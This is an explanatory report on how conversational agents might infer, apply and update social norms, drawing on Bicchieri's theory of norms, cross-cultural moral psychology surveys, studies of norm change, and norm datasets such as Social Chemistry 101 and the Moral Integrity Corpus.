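# How Conversational Agents Infer, Apply and Update Social Norms Across Cultures and Over Time

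## What are social norms, and what would a conversational agent do with them?

Conversational agents, also called dialogue systems, are programs that converse in natural language. Most of those in use today run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them for code and summaries, and also for advice about their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they themselves should do. Of those requests, 26% concerned work and careers and 12% concerned relationships.

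Advice of this kind relies on social norms, the informal rules about what conduct a group accepts. Whether it is fine to correct a boss, or to ask a colleague what she earns, depends on what the people around the asker do and approve of. These norms differ between countries, and sometimes between offices in the same building, and they change over time. An agent that comments on conduct therefore has to work out which norms hold, use them in its replies, and revise those replies when the norms change. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) stated this aim for dialogue agents.

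### When a rule counts as a social norm

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms by people's preferences and beliefs. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies in a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it there on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, is that enough other members follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough people think members ought to follow it. Some people conform only if their normative expectation includes the prospect of punishment or reward.

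A person cutting a cake may want the biggest slice. If she cuts evenly because she thinks people generally do, and because she believes the others expect it of her, she is following a norm. The test is whether she would stop wanting to cut evenly if she came to believe that others grab what they can, or that nobody expected fairness of her.

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version in *The Rules We Live By*, the book's opening chapter, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Someone who cares only about the payoff will defect whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and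 1 beats 0. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation, and whose expectations are met, most prefers mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and lastly being cheated. Her best reply is to do whatever the other player does, so her choice depends on what she believes about that player. This fits experiments with repeated rounds, in which cooperation starts high and drops steeply once some players defect.

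This definition makes norms hard for a program to identify. It is relative to a population, so a rule can be a norm in one group and not in another. Observing behaviour is also not enough. A rule against staring at strangers produces only an absence of staring, which might have other causes. Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no one would offer help, and hunted alone so as not to meet anyone they would have to share with. An observer counting gifts would have missed the norm of reciprocity they were evading.

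The beliefs that sustain a norm can also be wrong. In Oregon in the early 1970s, all the landlords in one set of interviews said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Because norms depend on expectations, they can break down quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of smoking in public without asking permission, which long drew no comment and then became unacceptable.

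None of this requires the agent to have such preferences of its own. Browning and LeCun, in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, argued that chatbots loosely conform to human norms without being bound by them, since they have no reputation to defend and feel no shame. Their examples come from the early chatbots in the Bing and Google search engines, and they concluded that such systems could not be trusted as social partners. To give advice, however, an agent only needs a correct picture of what the people around the user expect of one another.

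### Habits, conventions, laws and moral convictions

Several other kinds of regular behaviour look like norms from outside. Brushing your teeth every morning is a habit, because you have your own reasons for it and would carry on if everyone else stopped. A convention depends on what others do, but following it serves a person's own interest. For example, traders on a stock exchange floor use finger signals to show how many shares they want. A trader who invents her own signals loses the deal, but nobody blames her for it.

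Laws are codified and carry formal penalties, and they can differ from the local norm, as in a country that outlaws bribing officials while most people practise and tolerate it. A personal moral conviction does not depend on other people. In Bicchieri's account, someone who would never kill a person he dislikes would still recoil from it in a place without rules or rights.

Bicchieri admits that the boundaries blur in practice. Driving on the right is a standard example of a convention, but people blame reckless drivers for endangering others, so the rule has come to resemble a norm. Moral convictions can also erode, as in a community where murder happens daily and most people condone it. Bicchieri therefore distinguishes rules by people's attitudes to them rather than by their content. In one office, dressing down on Fridays is a fashion that anyone may ignore, while in a Los Angeles gang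 the dress code signals loyalty and members punish those who break it. An agent that had only the wording of a dress code could not tell these cases apart, and might reprimand the office worker for ignoring it or tell the gang member that ignoring it is harmless.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much weight punishment should carry. Bicchieri holds that a norm can exist without any enforcement, since some people conform simply because they find others' expectations reasonable. Browning and LeCun distinguish norms from mere conventions by people's readiness to sanction violators. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models can pick up a group's norms, also includes sanctioning in its account.

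The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence of a norm. If sanctions are essential, an agent should watch how people treat someone who breaks the rule. Wynn and colleagues point out that these reactions usually give little information, because people go quiet, keep their distance or shut the offender out, often without saying which rule the offender broke.

### Rules of thumb

A computer program cannot store a population's expectations directly, so researchers write norms as short sentences. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) calls such a sentence a rule of thumb and defines it as the judgment of an action. In the paper's example, "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", the judgment is "it's rude" and the action is running the blender at 5am.

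Several conflicting rules can apply to the same situation. For "punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list the rules that it is unacceptable to injure a person, that people should not steal, that it is bad to betray a friend and that it is OK to want revenge. Some of these apply to the narrator's behavior and others to the friend's.

Rules of thumb in this sense describe what people in some group approve of, rather than prescribe what anyone ought to do. They also contain much less information than a norm in Bicchieri's sense. The sentence about the blender leaves out who shares the judgment and how far those people expect one another to act on it. Forbes and colleagues studied only English-speaking cultures in North America, but a reader could not tell this from the wording of any single rule.

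Writing a norm down makes it explicit, as when a notice in the hallway bans noise before seven. If the residents keep quiet without a notice, because each believes the others do too and would mind the noise, the norm is implicit, and a newcomer has to work it out.

### How a language model takes in a rule

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write a reply, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) gives the probability of a whole reply as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The model starts from a prompt, which contains the user's message and any instructions the developer has put before it, so a rule of thumb in the prompt can shift the probability of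 every token that follows.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train a model in at least two stages, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains. They first pre-train it on a vast body of text. They then fine-tune it, which *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes as updating the weights on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose.

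A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while an experimenter varies something else, typically the prompt. If a frozen model's replies shift consistently when the experimenter adds a new rule to the prompt, the rule caused the shift, not retraining. A model's default norm is the one it follows when it gets no rule and no hint of the place or group.

### Inferring, applying and adapting to a norm

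A user might tell an agent, "I told my manager in front of the team that his plan was wrong." The agent would have to consider two rules of thumb, that it is good to voice disagreement openly and that one should not embarrass a senior person in public.

Norm inference is working out which rule holds in this user's team. If the user mentioned earlier that the manager opens every meeting by asking for objections and thanks whoever finds a flaw, a good agent infers that open disagreement is normal there. If the user has given no such clue, it asks what the team is like or explains that the answer depends on it. An agent fails if it assumes its default norm and congratulates the user, or if it reads too much into one ambiguous detail. For example, if the room fell silent after the remark, the team may have disapproved or may have been thinking about the plan.

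Norm application starts once the agent has a rule, whether it inferred the rule or received it in the prompt. Suppose the rule is not to embarrass a senior person in public, and the user has publicly objected to a manager's plan. A successful reply would tell the user that the setting was the problem, and might suggest speaking to the manager privately, without asking the user to drop the objection. An agent can fail here even with the right rule. It might repeat the rule but then praise the user's courage, or it might apply the rule too broadly and advise the user never to contradict a manager.

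Norm adaptation is changing the reply correctly when somebody replaces, adds or withdraws a rule. If the user explains that this happened at a new firm where people argue openly, the agent should approve of the criticism instead of cautioning against it. If the user adds the rule about seniors and keeps the one about openness, the agent has to reconcile them, perhaps by defending the criticism and suggesting a gentler way to put it next time. If the user withdraws both, the agent should fall back on its default. An agent can fail to adapt by repeating its old advice under the new rule. It can also overshoot, for instance by treating a rule in favour of open disagreement as permission to insult people, or by applying the new firm's rule to a story about the old one.

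A single good reply is weak evidence of adaptation, because an agent that favours plain speaking by default will answer well under a rule that calls for openness even if it ignores the rule. To find out whether the rule had any effect, a tester has to keep the user's sentence fixed, swap in the opposite rule and see whether the reply changes accordingly. Inference needs a separate test because, as Wynn and colleagues observe, stating the norm outright reduces the task to following an instruction. Recent benchmarks also measure such abilities separately. For example, *SCENE* (2026) puts a model into a simulated group chat and measures how well it infers a hidden norm, recognises a sanction and adapts to it.

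### The trouble with a fixed reply

A courteous manner that suits one group can offend another, so developers who gave their agent a single manner would avoid much of this difficulty but risk offending some users. Microsoft's *Match relevant social norms*, a guideline for designers of AI products, warns that an informal tone may seem friendly in the United States but impolite in more formal cultures. Norms can also be specific to a small group of friends. *LoSoNA* (2026), a benchmark on the norms of group chats, opens with college friends who answer bad news with a practical next step or a diagnostic question, so a newcomer who offers sympathy every time seems awkward.

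People from different cultures can interpret the same sentence very differently. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) studies taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect the other person to refuse. For example, a taxi driver might tell a passenger at the end of a ride to be his guest this time. In many countries, "That's very kind, thank you so much!" would be a gracious answer, but in Iran the passenger should insist on paying.

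Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave scenarios like this to people and to language models. When a scenario called for taarof, native Persian speakers responded appropriately 81.8% of the time and participants from outside Iran 42.3%. Llama 3, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, responded appropriately 41.7% of the time, although an automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5% of its replies as polite or somewhat polite. A developer who screened those replies for general politeness would have passed most of the ones that broke the Iranian norm.

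## How much do norms differ across cultures and over time?

How much norms differ across cultures depends on the norm. Most outsiders miss the rule behind Iranian taarof, but psychologists' surveys of dozens of societies show that people in distant countries largely agree on whether one may sing in a library. They disagree far more about whether an act that hurts nobody can be wrong, and on that question neighbours in one city can disagree more than students on two continents. Over the past twenty years, everyday manners have shifted only slightly, while some moral attitudes have changed within a generation.

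### When an act hurts nobody

The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued in the 1980s that even young children sort rules by their consequences. A child will say that hitting is wrong in any country, even if adults allow it, because it hurts. The same child will say that a boy should wear his uniform to school, but that he could wear jeans at a school that didn't require one. Turiel called the rule against hitting moral and the rule about uniforms conventional. In his view, particular rules vary between cultures, but moral rules everywhere concern harm, rights or justice. Studies in several non-Western countries found that children there made the same distinction.

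The anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues disputed this in 1987, after interviewing Brahmin and low-caste people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar. Their Indian participants treated rules about food, clothing and the roles of the sexes as obligations for everyone, while Americans regarded some of the same rules as conventions. Turiel and colleagues answered that the acts had different meanings in the two places. In one story, a widow eats fish. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish would stimulate her sexual appetite, leading her to act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans saw no victim, but the two groups might well agree that it is wrong to harm a spouse and differ only about whether a widow does so by eating fish.

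Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to avoid this objection by using stories without victims. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor northeast and Porto Alegre in the wealthier south. Each city's sample had 30 adults and 30 children of high socioeconomic status, and the same numbers of low status. The high-status adults were university students.

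An interviewer told people stories in which a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with the rags, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a son breaks his promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing it would bother the listener, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. Finally, the interviewer described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK. Anyone who condemned one of the customs was treating the rule as moral in Turiel's sense.

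These are the adults' answers, averaged over the five stories they heard:

| City | Status | Would stop or punish the act | Thinks it wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | Low | 63% | 70% |
| Recife | High | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre | Low | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre | High | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia | Low | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia | High | 19% | 14% |

The gap between classes was wide in every city, while poorer adults gave similar answers in all three. The students in Philadelphia answered more like students in Brazil than like their poorer neighbours. Children's answers did differ by city, and even high-status children in Recife judged 82% of the acts to be wrong everywhere, compared with 25% for those in Philadelphia. Haidt wrote in a summary on his website that morals had varied much more by social class within nations than between Brazil and the United States.

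Differing beliefs about harm do not explain the class gap. Adults named a possible victim, often the actor himself, in 38% of cases, with no significant difference between groups. When Haidt and colleagues looked only at cases where a participant had called the act both harmless and offensive, 60% of poorer Philadelphians still thought it wrong in any country, compared with 10% of the students. Strength of feeling does not explain the differences between cities either, since Philadelphians were the most likely to say the acts would bother them.

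The groups differed in how closely their judgments followed their feelings. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, being bothered by an act matched the verdict "wrong anywhere" 70% of the time, while seeing harm in it matched 56% of the time. In the permissive groups, seeing harm matched the verdict more often than being bothered did (66% against 55%). The results also supported a weaker form of Turiel's distinction. Adults in all three cities distinguished pushing a child off a swing from breaking a dress code, but the difference was larger in Philadelphia than in Recife, and among Recife's poorer children it was not distinguishable from zero.

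Each group had 30 people, so the percentages are rough. All the richer participants in Philadelphia were White and all the poorer ones Black, and the groups also differed in religion and schooling, so the study cannot identify what it is about class that matters. It does show that a city is too large a unit for predicting this kind of judgment. An agent told only that a user lives in Philadelphia could not predict whether she would find the dog story immoral or merely revolting.

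### Moral foundations and the dispute about harm

Shweder had proposed that people argue about morals by appealing to individual rights and welfare, to duties within a community, or to purity and the sacred. Haidt and colleagues sorted their participants' justifications into these three categories. The Philadelphia students appealed to individual rights and welfare in 59% of their justifications, compared with 16% for poorer adults in the same city.

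Moral foundations theory, which Haidt and other psychologists went on to develop, extends this idea. Its claim is that moral judgment grows out of a small set of intuitive concerns that people everywhere share:

- care, which makes cruelty and suffering seem wrong;
- fairness, which condemns cheating and unequal treatment;
- liberty, which resists being dominated;
- loyalty to one's family, group or country;
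- authority, which asks for respect toward superiors and traditions;
- sanctity, also called purity, which condemns what seems degrading or disgusting.

Psychologists often call care, fairness and liberty individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and call the other three binding, because they hold groups together. Societies differ in how much weight they give to each. Someone who condemns the woman with the flag gives loyalty more weight than the Philadelphia students did.

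Critics of the theory include Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, whose rival account, dyadic morality, holds that every moral judgment rests on perceived harm. They would say that a person who condemns the flag story senses an injury to the nation, even if she struggles to name it. Haidt and colleagues had proposed that people often condemn first and look for harm afterwards. One child, asked what was wrong with using a flag as a rag, suggested hesitantly that it might clog the drain. Such interviews cannot settle which comes first, because participants report the harm only after they have judged the story. Haidt and colleagues admitted that they could not tell whether their permissive participants had judged by harm or had cited it to defend a judgment they had already made.

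The other criticism is that the questionnaire researchers had long used to score people on the foundations performed unevenly outside Western samples. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) describes how a team developed a replacement. They tested candidate questions in the United States, Ecuador and China, then gave 50 of them to 3,902 people in 19 nations and kept 36. The new version splits fairness into equality and proportionality, meaning reward according to contribution, since people who value one need not value the other. This split suggests that the number of foundations depends partly on how researchers ask about them. Purity was the foundation most closely tied to cultural differences, which agrees with the stories about the dog and the chicken.

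Questionnaires can also hide real differences. For decades, surveys suggested that Americans were as collectivist as people in China or Japan. *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research with 12,000 people in 100 cultures that traced this odd result to a confusion between warm feelings for one's group and binding duties toward it. An American who loves her grandmother may score high on questions about warm feelings without feeling any obligation to take her in.

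### What societies have in common

The strongest evidence for shared morals comes from anthropologists' field reports. In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory of morality as cooperation, which is the idea that moral rules solve recurring problems of living together. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what others already possess. The researchers searched ethnographic accounts of 60 societies, from more than 600 sources, for passages in which people judged such behaviour good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception was on the Micronesian islands of Chuuk, where people admired a man who stole openly, because it showed that he was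 not afraid of the others.

Two societies that agree at this level can still disagree about particular cases. Both can praise helping one's family and dividing goods fairly, yet disagree about an official who gives his nephew a job. The seven rules also don't specify how to follow them, which an agent needs to know. Iranians and Canadians both approve of generosity, but only the Iranian passenger has to insist on paying the driver.

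Other researchers have asked whom people feel obliged to care about. Kirkland and colleagues (2022) describe the instrument most of them use, the Moral Expansiveness Scale, on which people place entities inside or outside their moral circle. Dolan (2026), in *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?*, reports on a study in the *European Journal of Social Psychology* in which university students from 41 cultural groups used the scale to sort 30 entities into four rings of moral standing. Nearly everywhere, family and friends ranked highest and violent criminals lowest, and this pattern was most consistent in nations culturally close to the United States. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* reports a similar order among Chinese participants, with family at the centre, fellow citizens further out, foreigners at the fringe and evildoers beyond it.

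The 41 groups disagreed about the middle of the ranking, where only 21 placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (Law et al., 2025) examined the same choice in student samples and in nationally representative surveys of about 640,000 people. At least a quarter of participants valued nature over humans, and about 35% valued humans over nature. Most of the disagreement was between people living in the same country, as characteristics of the nation explained only 5 to 7% of the variation in the moral worth people assigned.

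The survey of 41 groups may understate how much norms differ across cultures because it sampled students. Thirty years earlier, Haidt and colleagues had warned, based on interviews in Brazil, that students in different countries may resemble one another more than they resemble their poorer neighbours.

### Everyday conduct in 90 societies

Users will mostly ask agents about everyday behaviour, such as whether it was rude to take a call on the bus. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of such norms. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the researchers surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 kinds of behaviour, including arguing, crying, flirting, eating and using a mobile phone, in ten situations, including a funeral, a job interview, a library, a bus and a party. Participants rated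 a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate".

In a separate task, people judged whether someone who disapproved of the behaviour would object that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. They considered kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema senseless. To measure values, the researchers posed short dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. A society scored high on what they call individualistic morality if its members tended to put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

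Ratings of how out of place each combination was followed much the same order in every society, and Eriksson and colleagues conclude that norms vary far more across situations than across societies. People also agreed about the reasons. Ratings from the more individualistic half of the societies and the less individualistic half correlated at 0.96 for how vulgar each combination was and at 0.92 for how inconsiderate it was.

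How much the situation matters depends on why people object to a behavior. Whether they find it vulgar depends mostly on the act itself. Only 9% of the variation in vulgarity depended on anything else, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lack of sense. An agent can therefore judge fairly well whether people will find swearing vulgar without knowing where it happened, but it cannot tell whether loud laughter was inconsiderate without knowing whether the user was at a party or in a library.

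Societies that scored higher on individualistic morality were more permissive overall, and this score accounted for 57% of the variation in average ratings between countries. The effect is modest. Each additional point of individualistic morality went with an average rating 0.28 points higher, so the full range from Ethiopia to Sweden corresponds to about 0.9 points on a scale that spans five points. Individualistic societies were especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour and comparatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. As a rule of thumb for people who move abroad, Eriksson and colleagues suggest that norms for everyday behaviour will probably be the same as at home, but that people in a less individualistic society may be somewhat stricter, mainly about vulgarity.

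IESE Insight's *The global grammar of workplace norms*, a summary for managers from the business school of one of the coauthors, takes this to mean that context matters more than nationality. That is a fair reading for the behaviours in the survey, but the survey asked about broad categories. It can show that people everywhere may talk at a party, but not what they may say there, and it would not detect taarof at all. It did not cover situations in which rank or group loyalty matters, so it is little help with the case of the user who contradicted a manager in public. Eriksson and colleagues also had to omit some questions to satisfy local ethics committees. The Saudi survey left out kissing, and the Kuwaiti one left out both kissing and flirting, so ratings are missing where they might have been among the most severe.

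These were convenience samples with an average age of 27, and 55% of the participants were known to be students. The high share of students is less of a concern than usual because students and non-students hardly differed in individualistic morality, and the societies' scores on related values correlated with those from representative surveys.

### Tight and loose cultures

Two countries can have the same rule and react very differently when someone breaks it. The psychologist Michele Gelfand calls a culture tight if its norms are strong and people tolerate little deviation, and loose if its norms are weak and people tolerate a lot of it. In a study published in 2011, she and her colleagues asked 6,823 people in 33 nations how much they agreed that, for example, their country has many norms people are supposed to follow. Pakistan, Malaysia and India were among the tightest, and Ukraine, Estonia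 and Hungary among the loosest. Tight nations tended to have a history of dense population, scarce resources, disease or conflict with neighbours. The researchers suggest that people become less forgiving under such threats because coordination is more valuable, though a correlation across 33 countries cannot prove this.

A single tightness score doesn't show which behaviors a society is strict about. Eriksson and colleagues observe that the more permissive societies in their survey would count as loose but were comparatively hard on people who inconvenience others. For example, a Swede may not mind swearing but may resent someone who talks through a film.

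Societies also differ in how people react to rule-breaking. IESE Insight describes an earlier study of 57 societies by some of the same researchers. In all of them, the more inappropriate people thought a behaviour was, the more acceptable they found it to punish. But people in prosperous and egalitarian societies approved less of open reprimands and relied more on gossip and quiet exclusion. An agent that learned norms from recorded rebukes would conclude that these societies had few norms.

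### What changed in twenty years

Gelfand's team collected ratings of everyday behaviour between 2000 and 2003, and Eriksson and colleagues reused twelve of the behaviours and all ten situations to compare ratings over time. Their main analysis covers 22 societies. The paper's title refers to norms becoming more permissive, but the overall rise was 0.03 of a point, too small to notice in daily life. More strikingly, people in 2023 disapproved of nearly the same behaviours as people in the early 2000s.

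The small average conceals larger movements in opposite directions:

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 90.9% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

Eriksson and colleagues expected morals worldwide to become more individualistic, and therefore stricter about inconsiderate acts and more relaxed about vulgar ones. People had instead become stricter about both. In IESE Insight, coauthor Alvaro San Martin sums up the trend as "The world is moving from purity to care", which fits the result for inconsiderate acts better than the result for vulgar ones. An idea that Eriksson and colleagues borrow from Schein and Gray could reconcile the two results. If people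 now see a crude remark as hurting whoever has to hear it, growing concern for others would make them condemn it more even as their own distaste for crudity fades. The survey did not test this explanation.

Acceptance of crying was measured at only two dates, so we cannot tell whether it grew steadily or jumped in the last few years. The older survey did not cover mobile phones, so no trend can be measured for them.

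Opinions on contested moral questions have changed much more than manners, so an agent that assumed the same rate of change for every topic would be wrong about most of them. In Gallup's polls, 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996 and 70% did in 2021. The shift is even greater over longer periods. Kirkland and colleagues cite estimates that the rate of violent death in Europe fell 10- to 50-fold from the Middle Ages to the twentieth century, and note that concern for distant strangers, animals and the environment widened over the same period.

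### How norms change

In a 2010 essay in *Nature*, "How do morals change?", the psychologist Paul Bloom disagreed with colleagues who explained moral judgment by gut feelings alone. Such feelings may explain why people condemn slavery today, but they do not explain what changed since the nineteenth century, when many people felt differently. Bloom attributed the change partly to contact between groups and to stories that lead readers to imagine another person's life, and in large part to deliberate argument. Once someone has publicly given a reason why her own suffering matters, it becomes awkward to explain why the same reason should not apply to a stranger's. Bloom's argument does not require most people to reason their way to new views, since a few may do so and others can then adopt their conclusions as feelings.

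This sort of persuasion is slow, but norms sometimes collapse within weeks. The economist Timur Kuran explained such collapses by "preference falsification", in which people hide opinions they believe others would punish. The Oregon landlords who misjudged their peers were in a similar position. Opinion can turn against a norm for years without visible effect, because people take each other's silence for agreement, until an election, a protest or a published survey reveals how many oppose it.

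An experiment in Saudi Arabia tested this directly. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that the great majority of the young married men they surveyed privately approved of women working outside the home, but substantially underestimated how many others felt the same. When the researchers told some of them the real figure, those men were more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for work. Learning what others thought was enough to change what the men did, as Bicchieri's account of norms would predict.

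A simple model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why it is hard to predict when a norm will change. In the model, a hundred people privately dislike a rule, but they differ in how many others must break it before they will. One person needs no one else to go first, another needs one person, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks the rule, the second follows, and soon all hundred have broken it. But if the person who needed one example needs two instead, the first person breaks the rule and nobody follows. Opinion in the two groups is almost identical, so no survey of average attitudes would distinguish them.

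Damon Centola and colleagues produced tipping points of this kind in an experiment published in *Science* in 2018. They put people into ten online groups of 20 to 30 and repeatedly paired them off to name a person in a photograph. Partners earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they did not, and each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who insisted on a different name. Groups kept the old name when there were few confederates, but nearly everyone switched when confederates made up about a quarter of the group.

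The 25% figure does not carry over directly to social norms. Nobody in the experiment cared which name won, so the rule was a convention in Bicchieri's sense, like the traders' finger signals. A committed minority would presumably need to be larger where people have an interest in the old rule or punish those who break it. In the model behind the experiment, the threshold also depends on how many past rounds people remember. The pattern of change does carry over, with a long period in which nothing seems to happen followed by a rapid switch.

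*A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues, gives a reason to expect explicit and implicit norms to change in different ways. It proposes that people mostly decide how to act by completing a pattern, as if asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one, and compares this process to a language model continuing a text. An explicit norm enters the process as words, so a diner who hears that the legislature has banned smoking in restaurants can take the ban into account the same evening. An implicit norm lies in habits that people have built up from seeing what others do, praise and punish, so no one can repeal it, and it shifts only as people gather new experience.

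A stated norm and people's actual behavior can differ for a long time. A firm may announce that junior staff should challenge their managers, but its employees will keep quiet until they see someone object without coming to harm. In a language model, the corresponding difference is between a rule in the prompt and the tendencies stored in its weights.

### Situation, group and date

Suppose a user asks an agent whether it was unprofessional to cry at work. The evidence from the 90 societies suggests that the agent will usually learn more by asking what was happening at the time than by asking which country she lives in. Most people anywhere see crying after a colleague's death differently from crying in a salary negotiation.

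A user's cultural group matters more when rank is involved, when an act offends without harming anyone, or when a local code such as taarof applies. Even then, her country is only a rough guide. The agent would learn more from her profession, generation, religion or how her team behaves. If she works in a law firm in Porto Alegre, the average difference between Brazilian and American norms may not matter. The agent needs to know what these groups expect, whether or not they can all be equally right.

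The date is the easiest of these to overlook, because users rarely mention it. An agent that had learned its norms from etiquette columns from 2000 would judge the user's crying too harshly and be too relaxed about a colleague who flirts. The agent also has to notice when a story is old. If the user asks about something her father did in an office in 1975, the agent needs to consider what his colleagues expected then to understand him, although she may also want to know how people would see it today.

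## How can norms be written down for a machine?

An agent can take the situation, the group and the date into account only if its record of norms includes them. Researchers have built several such records since 2020. Some consist mainly of plain sentences, while others divide each norm into separate fields. The models first tested on these records are long obsolete, but later work still uses the records' terms. The format matters most when a norm changes, because somebody then has to find the old entry and decide what to edit.

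### Rules as plain sentences

Social Chemistry 101, the collection that introduced rules of thumb, contains 292,000 of them. Forbes and colleagues took 104,000 one-line situations from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a set of short everyday stories. Paid workers wrote one to five rules about each situation, as if explaining good and bad behaviour to a five-year-old.

The hardest part of writing down a norm was choosing how general to make it. If someone did not tip a cashier last Tuesday, the rule "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague, and a rule that mentions last Tuesday is too specific. Forbes and colleagues recommend "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores."

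The workers also labelled the rules on twelve dimensions, including the moral foundation involved, how good or bad the act is, what share of people would agree with the rule, whether the act is legal, and the cultural pressure for or against it. Forbes and colleagues trained models to estimate p(r | s, b), the probability of a rule r given a situation s and a chosen set of labels b. A developer could then request, for example, a rule about loyalty that most people accept. The best models of 2020 usually wrote relevant rules, but the rules often did not match all the requested labels.

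Adding a norm to this collection takes one sentence, but changing one is laborious. About 260,000 of the rules have unique wording, and nothing links those that express the same norm. A search for words beginning with "smok" finds 451 rules, including that it is bad to smoke, that you should not smoke inside and that it is okay to ask someone not to smoke in your car. If attitudes to smoking changed, an editor would have to read all 451 rules.

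The labels can also go out of date, and some are hard to interpret. Workers considered the law where they lived when they labeled legality. The legality of smoking marijuana depends on the state, but the public dataset leaves out the workers' demographic details.

The labels estimating how many people would agree with a rule are weaker still. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined 400 rules, each with estimates from 50 workers. They measured how closely the workers' estimates matched using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The result was −0.032, slightly below chance. Most of the other rules have labels from a single worker, so an agent should not treat these estimates as a measure of public opinion.

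### Labels for rules that conflict

In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) applied rules of thumb to chatbot replies. They put questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit to three chatbots of the time and selected 38,000 question-reply pairs. Three workers independently wrote a rule about each pair, which produced 99,000 distinct rules.

One question was whether the chatbot had ever smoked marijuana illegally. It replied that it smoked to relax and that this helped its anxiety. The reply conflicts with two rules, that using harmful substances is bad and that breaking the law is wrong. But it fits two others, that trying recreational drugs is okay and that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works.

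Delphi, a model trained on several collections of moral judgments, would give a single verdict in such a case. The corpus keeps all four rules, and the workers labelled each one with:

- whether the reply agrees with the rule, disagrees with it or does neither;
- what share of people worldwide probably accept the rule;
- how serious it is to break the rule, on a five-point scale;
- which moral foundations the rule involves.

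Each worker also wrote a new reply that fitted the rule or stayed neutral. A developer can use the labels to give more weight to rules that are widely accepted or serious to break.

If a state legalises marijuana, the rule against breaking the law stays the same, but a chatbot that admits to smoking it no longer violates that rule. An editor therefore has to change the label that records whether the reply agrees with the rule. If attitudes soften, the editor instead raises the estimated consensus for the rule about recreational drugs and lowers the severity of the rule about harmful substances. Ziems and colleagues expect norms about marijuana to change in this way, with people giving different weights to the same considerations. Reweighting is less useful for new conduct, such as recording a meeting with an AI assistant, because the collection may have no suitable rule.

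The quality of the labels varies. When other workers labelled the rules without seeing the conversations, their agreement was fair to moderate, with intraclass correlations between 0.42 and 0.72, where 1 would be complete agreement. Consensus was especially hard to judge, and people's predictions of that label had a correlation of only 0.17 with the recorded labels. All 186 workers were in the United States, so they had to guess what people in other countries think.

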